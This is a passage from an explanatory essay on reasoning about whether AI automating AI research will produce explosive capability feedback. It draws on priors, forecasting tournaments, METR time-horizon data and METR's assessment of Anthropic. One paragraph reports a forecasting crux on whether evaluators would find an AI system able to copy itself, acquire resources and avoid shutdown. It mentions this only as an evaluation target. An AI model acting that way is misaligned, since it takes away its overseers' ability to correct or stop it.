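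A 1% chance of a flaw does not seem too high. In 1862 Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's rate of cooling that the planet was between 20 million and 400 million years old. His arithmetic was correct, but he didn't know about radioactivity or that the hot rock beneath the crust moves, and the true age is 4.5 billion years. A forecast about a kind of research workforce that has never existed seems at least as likely to miss important facts as Kelvin's calculation.

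The table varies the assumptions, and its last two rows treat believers in the same way.

| What the argument concludes | Chance it is flawed | Probability of feedback if it is | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 50% | 99.4% |
| 99.9% | 20% | 50% | 90% |

The third row shows that a sceptic can lower the floor under the prior by choosing a tiny fallback, which is the probability they would hold without the argument. The formula sets no lower limit on the fallback. But the sceptic then needs a separate argument for such a low value, and that argument could also be flawed. The historical figures suggest a fallback between a fraction of a percent and several percent per decade.

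The legitimate way to reach a near-zero prior is through independent arguments. If six arguments would each be enough alone, and each has an independent 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all six fail is one in a trillion. The sceptics' main arguments are not independent. Steady growth in rich countries, the increasing effort needed to find new ideas and the measured returns to research are all based on research done by people. If automation changes how research works, these arguments could all fail together.

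### One scenario or the whole class

Explosive feedback can be likely even if every specific scenario of it is improbable, and people who dismiss it often have one such scenario in mind. A scenario might specify the month of full automation (one of 60), a value of r (one of 20 bands) and a deployment delay (one of ten). If all 12,000 such scenarios were equally probable, each would have a probability below 0.01%, but the class with r above 1 could still have a probability of one half. A forecast that doubling times will stay at exactly 4.5 months is no less specific, so it is improbable too.

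A near-zero prior can also come from multiplying probabilities. Explosive feedback might require that AI does nearly all the research, that compute doesn't hold it back and that ideas don't run out too fast. At 10% each, the product is one in a thousand, and at 1% each, one in a million. A long enough list of conditions can make nearly any event look impossible this way. But the multiplication is valid only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Someone who gives the first condition a 1% chance would be very surprised to see it met, and might then no longer give the second only 1%.

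How small a prior can reasonably be also depends on how many outcomes it covers. Explosive feedback doesn't require a singularity, so it includes even the temporary acceleration that Ord expects. A prior of one in a million on that would be very hard to defend after METR's findings at Anthropic. A sceptic can hold a much lower prior on the narrower hypothesis that AI will make a decade's worth of progress in a few months. Many arguments about who is being dogmatic go on longer than they need to because the two sides don't say which hypothesis they mean.

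### Observers who are almost sure

Good wrote that once a machine could outdo people at every intellectual task, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Taken literally, this gives an explosion a conditional probability of 1, which breaks Cromwell's rule just as the sceptic's 0 does. The feedback equation doesn't support this certainty, since full automation leads to an explosion only if r is above 1.

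Today's believers in explosive feedback are mostly more careful. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano argues that much faster capability gains are likely within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research. Because he calls this likely rather than certain, data could still change his mind.

Near-certainty that feedback will be explosive would require estimates of r that exclude values below 1, and the published estimates don't. The interval from 0.73 to 2.09 includes 1, and so does Tadepalli's interval for the efficiency route. Von Foerster's hyperbola fitted two thousand years of population data, far more than anyone has on AI, but it failed within a few decades.

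A subtler way to be dogmatic on this side is to adopt the log-normal curve that Li and colleagues fit to the interval as a complete statement of belief. The curve gives a 26% chance that r is 1 or less, but its lower tail is so thin that it puts a near-zero prior on the main sceptical positions. If Naam's "5–10× stronger" refers to r, he thinks that r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the curve gives values that low a probability of about one in 130 million. It gives about one in 1,900 to an r of 0.43 or less, where 0.43 is what remained of Ho and Whitfill's 1.29 after the compute correction. The interval describes uncertainty within one model, so the fallible-argument formula applies to it as much as to the sceptic's one in a million. Giving even 20% weight to a model in which compute holds research back would raise the probability of r being 0.43 or less to at least 10%.

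Believers can also explain away contrary evidence more easily. If feedback had to begin on a known date, ten doublings on a steady schedule would count against the hypothesis by billions to one, as in the earlier example. But a believer who thinks the feedback loop closes only when AI can do *all* the research can say after each year of steady growth that it hasn't closed yet, and may well be right. Each such year is then only very weak evidence against the hypothesis. The believer can make the hypothesis easier to test by naming in advance a degree of automation, such as 90% of research tasks, at which growth should already be speeding up beyond what budgets and compute explain.

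## Have forecasters come closer as evidence built up?

Forecasters seldom give a probability for explosive feedback. But they have argued for years about how dangerous AI is and when it will match people at most kinds of work, and researchers have recorded their probabilities. Those records show how far people with opposed priors move in practice.

### Opposed groups that shared their reasons

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the institute invited experts on the relevant risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The 169 participants were split roughly evenly between the two groups. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants were rewarded for accurate forecasts and for written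 reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They worked first alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's notes.

By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts' odds were still about eight times the superforecasters'. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the design should have produced agreement but did not in most categories of risk.

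The Forecasting Research Institute followed this up in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intense "adversarial collaboration", described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The organisers chose 22 participants because they disagreed. The concerned group consisted of domain experts, and the sceptical group mainly of superforecasters. They read each other's arguments, met online and searched for questions that might change their minds. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

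Measured in percentage points, the concerned group accounted for nearly all the movement. In odds, both groups moved by similar proportions. The concerned group's odds fell by a quarter and the sceptics' rose by a fifth, so the ratio between them shrank from about 333 to about 208. If each group had geometrically pooled its odds with the other's, the concerned group would have given the sceptics a weight of 5%, and the sceptics would have given the concerned group 3%. Two Bayesians who agreed on the likelihoods would have kept the ratio unchanged, so this small narrowing looks more like deference than conditioning on shared evidence.

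The institute considered several explanations for why views moved so little, and found little support for the idea that participants had not engaged or had misunderstood the other side. The journalist Dylan Matthews drew the same conclusion in an article that Ethical Psychology reposted. He argued that the collaboration should have moved people much more if they disagreed because they lacked information or had never met the opposing view. The groups had fairly similar expectations for the next few years, but differed more about the longer run and about how much evidence a claim of drastic change needs. Many sceptics thought that such claims carry a heavy burden of proof, which amounts to a low prior on drastic changes in general, including explosive feedback.

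The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and shift their views most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity in that time, and the concerned group gave 40%, so much of the disagreement was about speed. Neither study included a direct question about explosive feedback, and a person can expect fast feedback without expecting a catastrophe, or expect a catastrophe without fast feedback.

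Some of the 2022 forecasts can now be checked. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. Systems reached it in July 2025. If we treat the two groups as rival hypotheses, this result multiplies the odds in favour of the experts by 3.7. That is moderate evidence about who better forecasts AI progress in mathematics, but it bears only indirectly on extinction or explosive feedback. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that one aim of the tournament was to test whether people's short-term accuracy is related to their long-term forecasts of risk. The institute found no clear relationship.

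### How views moved in 2025 and 2026

The institute now surveys a standing panel every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from the summer of 2025 with answers from April and May 2026. Panelists rated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The mean for experts rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the mean for superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the two groups halved in nine months. The public's mean barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25, leaving it further below both groups.

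Group averages can converge even when individual forecasts do not. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point. Two people who saw the same nine months of news could therefore have moved in opposite directions.

The panel also forecast METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, the length of software task that a system completes four times out of five. The best value was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The first and third columns of numbers below are the panel's medians. The doubling times are calculated from those medians, counting from 20 April 2026 to the end of each forecast year.

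| Group | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours | Implied average doubling time until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 23 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 13 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 58 months |

The three groups nearly agreed about the next few readings but disagreed by nine years about a more distant date, which resembles the weak, short-range merging that Lehrer and Smorodinsky studied. All three also expected the trend to slow sharply, the opposite of explosive feedback. The early evidence went against this expectation. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to what the experts expected for December.

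An earlier wave of the same panel dealt more directly with explosive feedback. The institute designed it around the idea that AI-driven research might lead to an explosion of capabilities, as *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains, but asked about proxies. One was the best score on a set of hard programming problems, which the median expert put at 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out in a comment that 33% meant five problems out of fifteen, only two more than the leading models had already solved between them. The result counts against a slow forecast, but it hardly distinguishes explosive feedback from fast exponential growth, because the score would be equally unsurprising under both.

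Most published forecasts concern the date of general AI rather than explosive AI feedback. Assuming general AI arrives before 2100, the panel's median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These forecasts use a demanding definition, under which a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the medians in late July 2026 were August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". These dates span more than twenty years, largely because the definitions differ.

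None of them determines r. A forecaster can expect general AI in 2030 and think r will be 0.7 afterwards, so that a burst of progress fades. Another can expect general AI only in 2050, because robots, law and medicine take a long time, and still expect AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and accelerate it. Two people's dates for general AI can therefore move closer together without their probabilities for explosive feedback doing so.

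The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes forecasts that are closer to the question, because their milestones concern the automation of AI research itself. It also publishes its revisions, which lengthened its timelines during 2025 and shortened them in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder if it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had also shortened their estimates of the doubling time of METR's horizons, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively.

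Meanwhile, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, and by July they put the figure nearer 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported only slightly shorter timelines. They also began to look for ways to forecast without METR's time horizons, partly because people disagreed strongly about whether the horizon trend should be superexponential, and the answer could greatly change the forecast.

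Their largest revision came on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. METR, which had found the doubled pace described earlier, guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that on this guess AI alone raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical one (80% of an extra 0.9 is 0.72). Three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. Kokotajlo had also put the chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 at 50%. After METR's report, all the forecasters on the team thought one would probably arrive during 2027.

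Lifland and colleagues revised their views in the two ways described earlier in the discussion of Box. First, they conditioned by keeping the model and its priors and discarding every simulated future that did not show a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. In the remaining futures, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because the two values together imply slower growth than the November value usually does. Second, they criticised the model. A probability below 4% is the kind of result that Box's check flags, and they looked for the parameters or equations that had been wrong but reached no firm answer.

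Their new date does not require explosive feedback. One of their methods assumes that progress continues at its recent pace and still gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. What happens after that depends on r. Another method, which they take from Tom Davidson, gives superintelligence within about a year if a software-only singularity occurs. The forecasters have changed their views a lot on when full automation will come, but their published dates alone do not show how much they have changed their views on what it will lead to.

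Others changed their forecasts less in response to the same report. Mowshowitz made only minor changes, saying he had already made the major ones, and was surprised that METR's own staff had been surprised. He recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are treating one possibility as the baseline.

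### METR's time horizons

In January 2026, METR estimated that AI time horizons had doubled about every 197 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Progress since 2024 was about 2.2 times as fast as the long-run average. This difference is strong evidence against a constant rate since 2019, and a sceptic who had been sure of one should abandon that view.

It is much weaker evidence for feedback, because a steeper exponential that began in 2024 fits the same points. Suppose the doubling time either stays at 89 days or shrinks by 10% with each doubling. After 267 days, the horizon has doubled three times in the first case and 3.4 times in the second. A single horizon estimate could easily be off by 40% either way. With an error that large, one estimate at day 267 would favour the true hypothesis by a factor of only about 1.4 on average. The likelihood ratio between a faster exponential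 and early feedback is therefore near 1.

A longer record would separate the two hypotheses, but METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A 16-hour horizon that doubled every 89 days would reach 64 hours within six months. The measurements become unreliable at about the point where the hypotheses start to predict different values, and the series will contribute little more until METR has longer tasks.

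### Epoch's index and Anthropic's

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score on the index has risen faster since the spring of 2024, at about 15 points a year. It rose 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 a year.

A sceptic can count this year in their favour. If feedback had already made public systems improve 50% faster, at about 22 points a year, and a yearly figure could be off by about 3 points either way, then a gain of 16 points would be about seven times more probable under steady growth than under that faster growth. But this applies only to a believer who expected feedback to speed up public systems by now. If the believer expected that in 2027 or 2028, both hypotheses predict about 16 points this year, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

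Public systems also lag behind what companies use internally. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, and METR's assessment included unreleased Anthropic models. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz grants that anyone looking only at public models can argue for a single jump, at Mythos, and no other change in the rate.

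Taken at face value, the interval lies far from 1. If the error is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the scores are more than 3,000 times as probable under a rate of 1.9 as under a rate of 1. However, the result depends much more on the choice of analysis than on sampling error. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's reasonable alternatives gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. With the same error around each estimate, the factor falls to about 9 at 1.4 and to barely more than 1 at 1.1. A sceptic who suspects that an analysis with a low estimate is the right one can reasonably treat the evidence as weak.

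Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two of METR's own cautions: the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. The figure may also be too low, since further automation of research could speed progress up again.

The rise in successive estimates of the speed-up does not by itself show acceleration, because the estimates are not independent. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more and found no sustained doubling caused by AI. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR then got a higher figure, 1.9, because it added newer unreleased models to much the same data.

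The evidence about what caused the acceleration has improved. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not produce it, as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and thinks that AI's contribution has been growing. This counts against the outside-inputs explanation, but the acceleration could still be a one-off step, since one year of data about a faster rate is little evidence of whether the rate is still rising. The two AI-driven speed-ups that Lifland and colleagues use, 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, suggest that it is, but they rest on METR's judgement, which METR describes as very uncertain.

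Even people with full access interpreted the evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" a further threshold, for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic's policy sets this threshold at overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI is the plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, judges from the public version that Anthropic has crossed it.

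Outsiders cannot settle which reading is right. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem assumes that both observers see the same record. METR's staff could condition on the data, but outsiders had to rely on METR's summary of it, and a sceptic who distrusts that summary has little else to go on. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defends them by saying that the details would show other developers how to go faster.

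### Evidence from daily work

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because they came from quick, informal polls and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

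The figures could be honestly reported and still be weak evidence. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times faster and does nothing for the other half, the whole job gets done only 1.85 times as fast. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who has tried to infer the research speed-up from Anthropic's rising code output, likewise notes that faster coding can raise output only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck. The sceptics' doubts concern such bottlenecks, so high figures for coding have a likelihood ratio near 1 in this dispute.

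Economists have tried to model the bottlenecks explicitly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists, which a note from METR (2026) describes, uses simple models to work out how AI might speed up AI research. The economists judged that the feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining but were getting stronger. A sceptic and an open-minded observer could both have predicted this, since the sceptic expects the loops to strengthen and then level off before they become self-sustaining, while the open-minded observer thinks they may keep strengthening until they do.

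The most direct evidence for the sceptical side comes from real tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the length of task AI completes with 80% reliability in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's curve implies, and that the gap widens every month. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark, while real work is messier.

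If Naam is right, the slow growth in the length of real tasks matters more for feedback than a benchmark result would, because the loop runs on real research and not on test problems. A strong loop should have produced longer real tasks, so the slow growth counts against one. It is hard to say how heavily, because people may give AI harder work as it improves, and a record of assigned tasks would then understate the gain. Slow growth over four months is also compatible with a loop that has barely begun. The likelihood ratio seems to favour the sceptic by perhaps a few to one over the hypothesis that strong feedback is already under way. The slow growth gives much less reason to doubt feedback that starts after fuller automation.

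Cotra reads the autumn's evidence the other way, arguing that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She and Naam disagree partly because they use different data. Naam writes that he uses little from Anthropic because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, while Cotra's case rests on an assessment of Anthropic alone. Both could be right about the companies they describe, since METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks and the slow growth Naam describes applies to messy ones. McCandlish has promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace within weeks of METR's report.
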